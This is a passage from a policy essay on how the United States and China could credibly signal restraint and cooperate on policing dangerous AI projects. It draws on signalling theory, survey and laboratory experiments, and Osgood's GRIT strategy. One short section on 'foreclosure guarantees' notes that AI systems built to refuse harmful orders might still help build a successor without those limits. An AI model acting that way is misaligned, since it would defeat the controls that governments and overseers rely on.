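Imbrie, Daniels and Toner brought the four kinds into AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Their examples include public commitments to test AI models (tied hands), licensing requirements for algorithms (sunk), accounting tools for the chips in data centres (installment) and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible). The last example fits Quek's definition only loosely, because a government can recoup its investment in an interpretable model by using the model, whether or not it keeps its promises to a rival, whereas it would get back a deposit of chips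 only if it kept those promises.

### Promising restraint after a decisive lead

All these signals weaken if the sender expects to be much more powerful by the time its promise matters. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which the United States alone develops AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. This gives it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it can get its way by every lever of power and keep doing so indefinitely. Its rivals might fear *trampling*, the paper's term for threatening their survival as states, and might start a preventive war while they still could. Patell and Guest think that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but fear of it could be enough to cause the war. They ask how Washington could credibly promise to leave its rivals alone.

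They identify two obstacles that AI makes worse. The *power shift problem* is that other countries can still constrain the United States today, so its current behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do once they no longer could. The other is that the same penalty may matter less to a richer country. Losing $100 billion would hurt the United States now, but might hardly matter if AI had multiplied its economy.

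The *type shift problem* is a version of Rosato's point that intentions can change. Even without a new president, current officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

### Why an aggressive government would pay more to look harmless

In Fearon's model of threats, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. In Patell and Guest's reversed version, the sender wants to look harmless instead of resolute, and bluffing becomes very attractive. The United States, which will soon have its advantage, sends a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

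Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and that an aggressive United States would gain 50 by trampling its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained United States would give up at most 10 to be believed, because being believed only saves it a war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because being believed also lets it collect the 50. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. The numbers are invented, but Patell and Guest prove that the result holds for any numbers, as long as an aggressive government gains something by trampling its rival.

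Installment costs fail to reassure for the same reason, since the government bears them whether or not it disregards others' interests. A shift in power weakens the signal further, because installments that look large today may come due when the government is far richer.

Sunk costs work better for threats than for reassurance because a government that would really fight for an island usually values it more than a bluffer does, and so will give up more to convince its enemy. When a decisive advantage is at stake, a dishonest government has more to gain from being believed than an honest one.

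A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works differently, by removing the motive for betrayal. If trampling is worth 50 and the penalty is 55, even an aggressive United States does better by holding back. Both types will accept the penalty in advance and then keep the promise, so the rival never learns which type it faced. Unlike the pooling in Kydd's game, this is harmless, because the rival can be safe without knowing American intentions.

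Patell and Guest find one situation in which such a penalty would also separate the types. An aggressive government might fear that if it didn't use its advantage, its rival would catch up and endanger it. If it feared this more than an immediate war, it would refuse to bind itself to a large enough penalty, at least 60 in the example, and the refusal would reveal that it was aggressive. Sunk and installment costs would not separate the types even with this fear.

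With tied hands, it is hard to find anyone who would impose such a large penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. It would still lose something by cheating, since ruling by force may be less pleasant than being rich and admired, but probably not enough to deter it.

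Yoder reaches a similar view of assurances without assuming any decisive advantage. Voters are often hawkish and punish leaders more readily for conceding than for being tough. Allies might punish a government that breaks its word to a rival, but only if they matter to it, could credibly leave and dislike the breach. The host of the port project, however, would welcome a breach if Washington had promised to cut off its electricity sales. Yoder also quotes Fearon's warning that leaders are not held to the promises they make about the distant future, because "leaders and circumstances change over time".

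### Deposits

The condition for reducible costs is almost the same as for tied hands. An aggressive government holds back only if it would forfeit at least as much as it would gain. Patell and Guest still rate reducible costs among the more promising signals, because nobody has to be angry or strong enough to impose the penalty afterwards. The sender has already handed over the asset, and the holder need only keep it. Patell and Guest propose *escrow*, in which an independent party holds resources that the United States would lose if it broke its promise.

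Deciding when to return the deposit is hard. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive government can behave until then and attack the next day. One solution is to deposit something the owner can keep using, so the holder never has to return it. For example, Washington could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI, which would at least give America's rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

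The deposit must also be small enough for a legislature to approve and large enough to deter. Economic growth makes this harder, because a deposit large enough to deter a country today may be trivial to it once it has powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful. Deposited chips would lose value as better ones appear, so the depositor would have to keep adding more.

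Finally, a government strong enough to overpower a rival may be strong enough to take its deposit back. The holder could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike the rival and the holder at the same time. That is harder than striking the rival alone, though perhaps not much harder for a country with a decisive advantage.

A deposit also carries risks for a sincere government. In Patell and Guest's model, a depositor whose rival attacks anyway loses the deposit on top of the cost of the war. In practice, the holder might also be dishonest or give in to pressure from the other side. Washington already restricts Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, so Beijing would want a holder that Washington could not pressure. Washington would worry just as much about Chinese influence over the holder.

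An automatic penalty can reduce the need to trust whoever would otherwise decide whether to impose it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, so nobody had to assemble a majority in favour of punishment. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a partial precedent for what they call *automatic degradation*, in which credible evidence of an American first strike would cause important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, to be locked or destroyed. A heavier penalty would make a false alarm more damaging, and a rival would have good reason to fake the evidence.

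### Giving up the option altogether

A government could instead make itself unable to break the promise. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats to defend distant allies believable. Patell and Guest apply it to promises of restraint and call the result a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed for trampling, or that refuse to help with it whoever gives the order. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A rival certain of such a guarantee would have no reason to care about American intentions.

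That certainty would be very hard to achieve. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably. A rival would have to check every advanced system it knew about and be sure that no secret ones existed. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest also warn that a technique for making an AI's behaviour permanent could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

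In joint enforcement, the option a government would give up is protecting a client. Manufacturers could, in principle, build chips that stop working unless both governments renew a licence every month. Beijing could then not keep a project like the one in the port running even if it wanted to. Patell and Guest discuss a related kind of hardware but say that it might take several years to develop, and the 30,000 chips already in the warehouse would have no such lock. A government that enforced the rules selectively could also use the double licence to switch off the other side's ordinary companies.

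A more modest version would remove the government's discretion without any new hardware. Washington could give the host state standing permission to cut off any data centre on an agreed list, and publicly promise not to object. Washington could still object in private, so this would only make shielding more awkward.

### When the shift is uncertain or gradual

Patell and Guest's bleakest results assume a rival that is sure the United States will gain an advantage and sure it is hostile. If a less certain rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from an American attempt to trample it, it should hold back from war as long as it puts the chance of that attempt at 10% or less. Patell and Guest write this limit as c/V_B, the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled.

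The rival might think there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to trample others. Multiplying these invented figures gives 6%, which is low enough that the rival would not attack even without any signal. Modest signals might keep the estimate below the level at which the rival would attack, so Patell and Guest think restraint is worth pursuing despite their proofs. A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would need reassurance only until then.

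Slower shifts in power cause a milder form of the same problem. Yoder argues that a hostile state that is growing stronger has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because early opposition could stop its rise. In the early 2000s, China showed little sign of wanting to overturn the American-led order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved in much the same way, since cooperation let it avoid containment and keep growing. Rising power makes a state's threats more credible, however, because a state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing when it is stronger.

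Yoder and Haynes nevertheless report that reassurance remains possible in later models that add shifting power to Kydd's. Yoder's more recent review cautions, however, that a large shift in these models often rules out complete separation. Signals reveal enough to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible goals, but the two sides still waste resources on lesser conflict. These findings are more hopeful than Patell and Guest's, probably because the weaker side in a gradual shift keeps some ability to resist, so a state caught cheating still has something to lose. How far either set of results applies to AI therefore depends on how large and sudden the shift in power is, which nobody knows yet.

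A declining state can also make its rival's signals more credible. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a policy of limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly if it will meet some opposition anyway. Washington could, for example, keep its chip export controls while working with Beijing against third parties. If Beijing had cooperated only to get the controls lifted, it would then lose its reason to cooperate, though a sincere Beijing would also get less in return.

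Yoder also suggests that the declining state withdraw from a region, so that the rising state can show what it does when nobody constrains it. In enforcement, Washington might leave a minor case entirely to Beijing and see how Beijing handles it.

Yoder's analysis has one rising state and one declining state. In AI, Washington may fear that China will catch up, and Beijing may fear that the United States will pull away. Each could then suspect the other of cooperating only until it makes a breakthrough.

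Different time horizons would add to the confusion. Haynes, in *A Question of Costliness*, shows that a receiver unsure of how much the sender cares about the future cannot easily tell how costly a signal is. If Beijing gave up the port model for a year, the sacrifice might be large if it is in a hurry and small if it thinks in decades, and Washington doesn't know which is true.

Uncertainty about the receiver's preferences may make a sender's behaviour more informative. In *Offsetting Uncertainty*, Haynes and Yoder model issues on which those preferences determine what counts as cooperation. A sender that does not know them cannot tailor its behaviour to them, so it has little reason to pretend and tends to pursue its real goals. For instance, if Beijing were unsure whether Washington would welcome a Chinese crackdown on open-weight developers, its treatment of those developers would be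 fairly honest evidence of its goals. If the two governments published a precise list of projects to stop, they would lose some of that evidence, because an insincere partner would know exactly what to imitate. They would probably still need the list, since without one neither could say that the other had broken its promise.

### Smaller prizes in policing third parties

If Beijing shielded the port project, it would gain a dangerous model and do an important company a favour, but it would not gain dominance over the United States, because the leading American companies already train on far more than 30,000 chips. Some signals are therefore more useful here than in Patell and Guest's setting.

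Their proof that sunk costs cannot separate sincere governments from dishonest ones depends on the dishonest government having more to gain from being believed. In joint enforcement, the dishonest government may have less to gain. Suppose a sincere Beijing values American help against dangerous projects at 30 because it fears an attack on its own power grid. A shielder that worries less about such attacks values that help at only 20, even counting what its client would earn in the meantime. An unrecoverable payment of 25, perhaps to compensate host states, would then show that Beijing was sincere. This holds only if the insincere partner is less afraid of an attack than the sincere one, which is plausible for a shielder but far from certain.

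A shielded third party would also become more valuable if the two governments tightened restraints at home. If they agreed not to train models above a certain size at home, for example, a start-up abroad might become the easiest way around the agreement, and either government might be tempted to use one as a proxy. If the start-up's model promised a decisive lead, sunk costs would again fail as a signal, as they do for Patell and Guest.

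Smaller prizes also make deposits more practical, because a deposit need only exceed the value of the project, not the value of dominating the world. But violations are harder to identify in enforcement than in the case Patell and Guest consider. A first strike is usually obvious, whereas a project may survive even though the government responsible for stopping it did its best.

Suppose Beijing forfeits a deposit worth 100 whenever a project it promised to stop continues. At the failure rates assumed earlier for the port case, a sincere Beijing would lose the deposit through bad luck in 40% of cases, while an insincere one would lose it in 90%. The deposit would still deter a shielder that valued the project at less than 100. But a sincere partner, which should have recovered every deposit in full, would lose an average of 40 per promise and might reasonably refuse to sign.

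A fairer rule would make Beijing forfeit the deposit if it failed to take specific steps that an outsider can check, such as bringing the engineers home by a set date or handing over the company's payroll. But a government shielding a client could take all of these steps and still warn the client in private.

Audience costs probably work even less well here than in Patell and Guest's case. They worry that voters would not punish a president for breaking the promise, but in joint enforcement voters might punish a government for keeping it. Many Chinese citizens would dislike seeing their government prosecute a successful company at American request, and Americans would feel the same if the roles were reversed. The public might object less if the governments first explained what the model in the port could do.

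### Changes of government

The Iran deal shows how a change of government can undo a promise. Barack Obama's administration agreed to it in 2015, and Donald Trump's withdrew in 2018. Its snapback provision could restore sanctions on Iran, but no equivalent automatic penalty applied if the United States withdrew. An AI agreement would face the same risk, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. China changes its leaders less often and less predictably, but a leader who stays in power can also change course.

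Patell and Guest model the problem as the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. In the earlier example, the rival would attack if it put that probability above 10%, even if it were certain the present government was restrained.

Joint enforcement can work despite more doubt, because an exploited partner loses much less than a trampled one. In the second round of Kydd's game, a sincere player cooperates as long as it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be sincere. Even after a perfectly convincing signal, it would stop cooperating once the chance that its partner had since turned insincere reached 50%. If a sincere government had a 10% chance each year of becoming permanently insincere, the chance that it was still sincere would be about 53% after six years and 48% after seven. The signal would therefore sustain cooperation for about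 six years, or less if it had not been fully convincing at first.

Penalties stay effective longer than evidence does. Patell and Guest assume in their calculation that a government that turned aggressive would trample its rival. But a government that would forfeit more than it could gain should hold back, whatever shaped its preferences. A large enough deposit could therefore restrain a shielder who replaced a sincere leader, unless the shielder valued the client's project more than anyone had expected when setting the amount.

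Domestic law could also slow a change of policy. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force, so that a president acting alone could not easily exploit an AI advantage. To police third-party projects, Congress could require the Commerce Department to act whenever both governments had found a project too dangerous. A new president could abandon such a statute less easily than a summit promise, but might enforce it slowly. China has no independent legislature that could constrain its leaders in this way. Patell and Guest also propose appointing officials with a record of restraint, but concede that such a record may not predict how an official would behave with far more power.

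They put some hope in continuing diplomacy, because each round of talks can give fresh evidence of what a government wants. Installment costs might do this more convincingly. A leader who inherits the joint monitoring office has to decide every year whether to keep funding it. If the office costs only money, an insincere successor might keep it open for appearances. But if its staff can inspect companies that the successor wants to protect, the successor would be tempted to close the office or obstruct it. Letting the inspections continue would then be evidence about the new government, not just the one that signed.

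## What experiments show about whether signals are believed

A government might overlook a convincing signal or explain it away, and a sincere partner would then have made its sacrifice for nothing. Theories of costly signalling mostly assume that this won't happen. Over the past decade, researchers have used laboratory games and surveys about hypothetical crises to study how people respond to costly signals.

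### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University in Indiana. They held 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each, collecting 8,046 observations. In every game, a computer paired the players at random and gave each one the prizes of either a sincere or an insincere player. Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was sincere. Yoder and Haynes varied those odds and the first-round stakes across the 18 combinations for which they had made predictions. After the first round, each player saw the partner's move, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

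The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, insincere players often faked cooperation, and sincere players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. At the highest stakes, sincere players made nearly 85% of them. Receivers' trust rose more after a risky cooperative move than after a safe one. But sincere players took fewer risks as the stakes rose, so pairs of them cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

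Sincere pairs still cooperated much less often than the model predicted. Yoder and Haynes had designed the game to favour cooperation, and in 14 of their 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that every sincere pair would cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the cooperation rate was highest at stakes of 0.6, where it was just over 40%. The rate peaked at 54% when the chance of a sincere partner was two thirds. When the chance was one third, between 60% and 80% of sincere pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

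Much of the shortfall came from players who would not cooperate first. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a sincere player would have gained by cooperating in the first round, given how people in the laboratory actually played. In those conditions, sincere players defected 43.4% of the time. This matters more when two sincere players meet, because if each defects 43% of the time, both will cooperate in the first round only about 32% of the time. Defecting also cost players money. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, a player who cooperated first could expect to earn 91 cents, against 65 cents for one who defected.

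Some of these players may have disliked risk, but their guesses suggest that they were also too pessimistic. When a partner cooperated, players who had cooperated raised their trust by about 25 percentage points on average, while players who had defected raised it by only 19. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Playing more games did not change how people behaved.

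A difference of six points matters most when trust is low. A player who starts at one third and gains 25 points ends at about 58%, while one who gains 19 points ends at about 52%, barely above the 50% that a sincere player needs to cooperate in the second round. (The averages cover several levels of trust, so this is only a rough guide.)

These results fully support neither Kydd nor the offensive realists. Reassurance worked about half the time at best, but it shouldn't have worked at all if intentions are unknowable. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, and that the insecurity of world politics does not force it on everyone. If so, the chances of an agreement between Washington and Beijing depend partly on who reads the signals. In preliminary trials with low trust, reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the model recommends, so two very suspicious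 governments might do better to start with slightly smaller stakes.

The players' task in the laboratory was in some ways easier than it would be in real life, because they knew the exact prizes and odds and always saw what their partner had done. But they could not talk to each other. Two governments can discuss a first step before either takes it, which might prevent some of the failures that come from each waiting for the other.

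### Large costs, small costs and recoverable costs

Quek compared the four kinds of cost in experiments on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z left a disputed piece of territory. The text then described one kind of cost. In the reducible version, for example, X had already incurred a cost and would get it back if it carried out its threat. The cost was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". People rated how likely X was to carry out its threat from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings are below.

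| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than a threat that cost nothing. The evidence for installment costs is weaker. A high installment cost raised the score by 0.35, but a gap that large would turn up about 15% of the time if the cost had no effect. Quek takes this as a sign that people discount future costs, which is discouraging for the joint monitoring office.

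Small costs did not raise the scores for the first three kinds. The scores fell slightly, though this could be due to chance. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, because the receiver wonders why the sender did not choose a costlier one. If reassurance works the same way, Washington could harm its case by offering the host of the port project a token sum for its lost electricity sales.

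Reducible costs were the exception, since the score rose by about 0.9 at each step. However, the reducible version also started from the lowest score. A threat that cost nothing scored from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the experiment, and because Quek assigned people to the experiments at random, the wording probably accounts for most of that difference. The reducible version scored slightly below tied hands at low cost and ended almost level with it, at 4.95 compared with 4.91. The results therefore show that people take a recoverable cost seriously even when it is small, but not that a deposit convinces people better than a public promise with an equal penalty.

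All four experiments were about threats, and reassurance may be harder to make believable. People may demand more proof of good intentions than of bad ones, because someone who wrongly dismisses a threat may be attacked, while wrongly dismissing a friendly gesture only means staying on guard, which feels safe. Quek also sensibly used unnamed countries, to isolate the effect of cost from people's opinions of real ones, but a Chinese deposit of chips would come from a country most Americans already have an opinion about.

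An earlier pair of experiments suggests that receivers can miss a signal completely. In Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, people played a game for money as the sender or receiver of a threat, in one experiment over the internet and in the other in a laboratory with a sample from MIT. Senders behaved roughly as theory predicts, since those assigned high resolve were more likely to sink a cost, according to Quek's later summary. But receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid. When the threat had cost the sender nothing, 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory backed down.

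The cost in those games was 2 on the ten-point scale, which in theory was enough to separate resolute senders from bluffers, so the receivers were ignoring good evidence. A sunk cost of the same size had no effect in the later survey. A government could therefore calculate how costly a signal must be to deter an insincere government from sending it, send that signal, and still fail to convince its rival. It would probably need to explain why the act was costly, or choose one so large that the cost was obvious.

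### Past conduct and broken promises

Two survey experiments tested promises of restraint rather than threats, and both involved China. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens action if Washington refuses. Some respondents read that China had kept a deal it made with Vietnam five years earlier to divide another group of islands, while others read that China had since pressed Vietnam to concede more.

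People who read that China had kept its deal with Vietnam were more inclined to believe its promise to leave American forces alone if it got its way (an average of 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4) than people who read that it had pressed Vietnam (1.72). Reading that China had kept the deal also made people about 13% less willing to resist its demand, without making its threat any less believable. So a government can apparently earn a reputation for restraint without looking weak, at least to the American public. But the effect was modest, as China's record with Vietnam accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how far people believed the promise.

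When respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, they believed its threat more, by 0.40 points, and its promise less, by 0.18. Cebul and colleagues reason that a strong state's promises are less believable because it can easily make another demand later. This fits Patell and Guest's worry that a promise of restraint becomes less credible as the country making it grows more powerful, although a military advantage in the East China Sea is far smaller than a decisive strategic advantage.

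A threat also needs a promise when a government pressures its partner to enforce an agreement. If Washington threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies unless Beijing closed the port project, Beijing would have to believe both that the sanctions would come if it refused and that they would not come if it complied. Its officials might look to precedents such as Libya, which Cebul and colleagues mention. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi sought American assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. In 2011, the United States intervened militarily against his government, arguably breaking its word.

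Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, points out a flaw in the experiment. In the version where China broke its deal with Vietnam, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents might have been reacting to the aggression and not to the broken promise. Takei separated the two in a survey of 1,515 Americans in May 2024. Everyone read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

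That extra information lowered China's score by 0.40 points on a four-point scale of how likely people were to believe its future commitments, and the share who were likely to believe them fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by 0.16 points and its share by only 5 percentage points, a drop in share that could be chance. Americans thus seem to judge the same conduct more harshly in a rival than in an ally. If American readers judged failures of enforcement in the same way, they would blame Beijing more for the port project's survival than they would blame Tokyo in an identical case. Beijing would then have to be more reliable than an American ally to earn the same trust.

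The same survey gives some reason for hope. News of the broken promise made people less confident that China would keep its word, but it made no clear difference to whether they wanted their government to work with China on shared problems.

A tied-hands promise of peace depends on voters punishing a leader who breaks it, and the evidence that they would is mixed. Takei notes that a 2015 survey by Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in 2023 and could not reproduce the result.

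There is better evidence that a rival's public expects such punishment, though again only for threats. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) reports a survey of 1,404 Americans, who correctly expected that the leader of a hostile state would be punished at home for backing down. If that extends to promises, Americans might be somewhat more likely to believe Xi if he said publicly that no Chinese company will accept a model from an unlicensed project. But they would first have to think that the Chinese public wanted him to keep the promise.

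### Sceptics and believers

People can also draw different conclusions from the same signal. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals pushed opinions further apart because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed the least reassurance to begin with. The researchers attribute this to *motivated scepticism*, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence.

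This could leave a government reassured on average but still unable to act. Suppose half the members of Congress think there is a 60% chance that Beijing is sincere, and the other half think there is a 20% chance. Beijing then prosecutes the managers of the Chinese company in the port, and the first half moves to 80% but the second only to 25%. Average trust rises from 40% to about 52%, which would be just enough for a sincere player to cooperate in Kydd's game. But half of Congress would still strongly doubt Beijing's sincerity, and could hold up the money or laws needed for joint enforcement.

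Sceptics may change their minds less than others without being biased. Suppose an act is four times as likely to come from a sincere Beijing as from an insincere one. A fair-minded person who starts out 50% confident that Beijing is sincere should move to 80%, while one who starts at 5% should move only to about 17%. Fair-minded and motivated sceptics would respond differently to further acts. If each act were independent evidence of the same strength, the fair-minded sceptic would reach about 46% after a second act and 77% after a third. A motivated sceptic could find a new excuse each time, such as deciding after the prosecution that the managers had merely fallen out with the Communist Party.

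Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender needs to know something about the receiver's outlook. Beijing should therefore ask what would impress the Americans who trust it least, and Washington should ask the same about Chinese officials. An act that pleases people who already favour cooperation may be of little use if they weren't the ones blocking it.

### Whether officials read signals differently

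Few officials have time for experiments, so most evidence comes from students and the general public. The main exception is Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, which compares members of the Israeli parliament with the Israeli public. Both groups judged a leader more resolute after a sunk-cost or tied-hands signal. The politicians disagreed considerably about how much weight to give a signal, and their views varied with their general outlook on foreign policy, not with their experience. Promoting more experienced officials may therefore do little to correct biased readings of signals.

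Other evidence on officials is indirect. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that elites are more patient than the public and better at thinking through what an opponent will do next. Their own results were similar when they looked only at the respondents who most resembled policymakers. They expect officials would react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly.

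Yoder and Haynes note that if officials reason better than students do, reassurance between governments could succeed more often than it did in their laboratory. But they doubt the gap is large, because their participants included economics majors from a highly ranked programme who should have understood the game. Better reasoning can also reduce trust, since an official who is good at seeing through an opponent may also be good at imagining how a friendly act could be a trick. Officials also have more to lose than the students, who risked only small sums. An official who trusts the wrong partner may lose a career or expose the country to an attack.

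The greatest gap in this evidence concerns China, because all of these experiments used participants in the United States or Israel. The results are some evidence of how Americans might read a signal from Beijing, but very little evidence of how Chinese officials would read one from Washington. Quek cites research suggesting that audience costs exist in authoritarian states too, but that research is about whether a leader can make a believable commitment, not how the leader interprets a foreign one.

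Cebul and colleagues recount the political scientist Thomas Christensen's argument that when American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong decided that the United States was bent on aggression and dismissed its later promises of restraint. A single case from 1950 cannot show how today's leaders would react, but it suggests that one alarming act can lead them to dismiss later reassurance. New American chip controls might have that effect if they came just before a proposal to close data centres together.

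None of these experiments involved a promise to act against a third party. A closer test would add a third player whom both partners had agreed to stop. Each partner would see whether that player survived, but not how hard the other partner had tried, and a sincere effort would sometimes fail. In the Purdue game, many players remained suspicious even after they had watched their partner cooperate. They would probably be more suspicious if they could not tell an honest failure from a betrayal.

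## Building trust through a sequence of small steps

Many of the students at Purdue lost money because they would not cooperate first. The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a way around this reluctance in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He argued that one superpower should start making small conciliatory moves on its own, without waiting for a treaty, and keep making them until its rival responded. He called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American Northwest, quotes a description of the plan as "an arms race in reverse" and six of Osgood's ground rules.

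### Osgood's rules

Under GRIT, a government announces each step before taking it and presents it as part of a deliberate policy. Suppose Beijing announced on 1 March that by 1 April it would recall every Chinese engineer working at an unlicensed data centre abroad. Washington would then know what to look for and would not have to guess why the engineers were leaving.

Beijing would recall the engineers on schedule whatever Washington did in the meantime. Osgood wanted initiatives to continue for a considerable time even if the rival ignored them or tension rose elsewhere, so Beijing would not cancel the recall if Washington imposed new chip controls on 15 March. Beijing gives up little by announcing the recall, so most of the evidence of its sincerity comes from carrying it out.

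The announcement also invites a response without demanding one or specifying its form. Washington could answer the recall by pressing the host state to inspect the warehouse. This flexibility is useful because rivals rarely have matching things to give up. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that parallel unilateral steps let states with different capabilities cooperate, since each state can tailor its own steps.

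The government keeps its means of defence throughout, and Osgood expected the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes each step as small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. GRIT also does not require a government to accept abuse. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), Lindskold and Collins programmed a GRIT player for a 30-round prisoner's dilemma and included some retaliation against exploitation.

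A country takes riskier steps only as its rival reciprocates. If Washington got the police into the warehouse, Beijing might next hand over the company's payroll. If Washington did nothing, Beijing would try another small step. Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place and to be hard to predict, which affects how much a rival can learn from them.

### Tit-for-tat and the size of the first step

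The best-known alternative is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The player retaliates immediately against cheating, but also against accidents. If sincere governments fail to stop projects 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, two of them playing tit-for-tat would soon retaliate against each other for bad luck. Under GRIT, a government keeps cooperating through such failures, but this gives an insincere partner more time to take advantage.

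Several modelling studies favour some generosity. According to *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, Jonathan Bendor and colleagues showed that cooperation is harder when players sometimes misread each other, so a government needs a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman simulated several strategies and had most success with a form of GRIT in which cooperation steadily grows. George Downs and David Rocke were more cautious about large gestures, which they expected to work when the rival probably does not prefer deadlock, the gestures are clear and the leader takes a long view. Enforcement against third parties is a poor way to make a clear gesture.

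A little laboratory evidence also supports promising to act without conditions. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had 48 people play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a programmed partner. After round 10, some received a note that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will", others received one that amounted to "I will cooperate", and the rest received nothing. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when the partner always cooperated. Because the partner kept its word and had nothing at stake, the experiment provides little evidence about whether governments would risk doing the same.

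Kydd's model implies a different starting point. When trust is at 20%, the first step should be between 40% and 67% as important as the later decision, which most people would not call small. Osgood relied instead on persistence. This can work if the sacrifices add up, since a government that would fake one minor concession may not want to make twenty. Steps that require no sacrifice don't build trust, however many there are.

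The two approaches also conflict over reversibility, since steps that are easy to reverse are easier to fake. After studying three Cold War cases, Bidgood and Revill recommend that a government that wants its rival to respond in kind take steps that are hard to reverse and costly enough to show genuine interest.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in about six weeks. In the following months, each announced cuts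 in military spending and in the production of nuclear bomb material, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe, according to the website Russia Matters.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it had succeeded, because the Soviets answered American steps in proportion, at least for a while. In his account, it stalled that autumn partly because of this success. Moscow had begun to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to match them or spoil the mood, at the risk of losing control of the process. West Germany was also objecting, and an election year was approaching. Bunn, in the Belfer Center article, thinks Etzioni overlooked further steps under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

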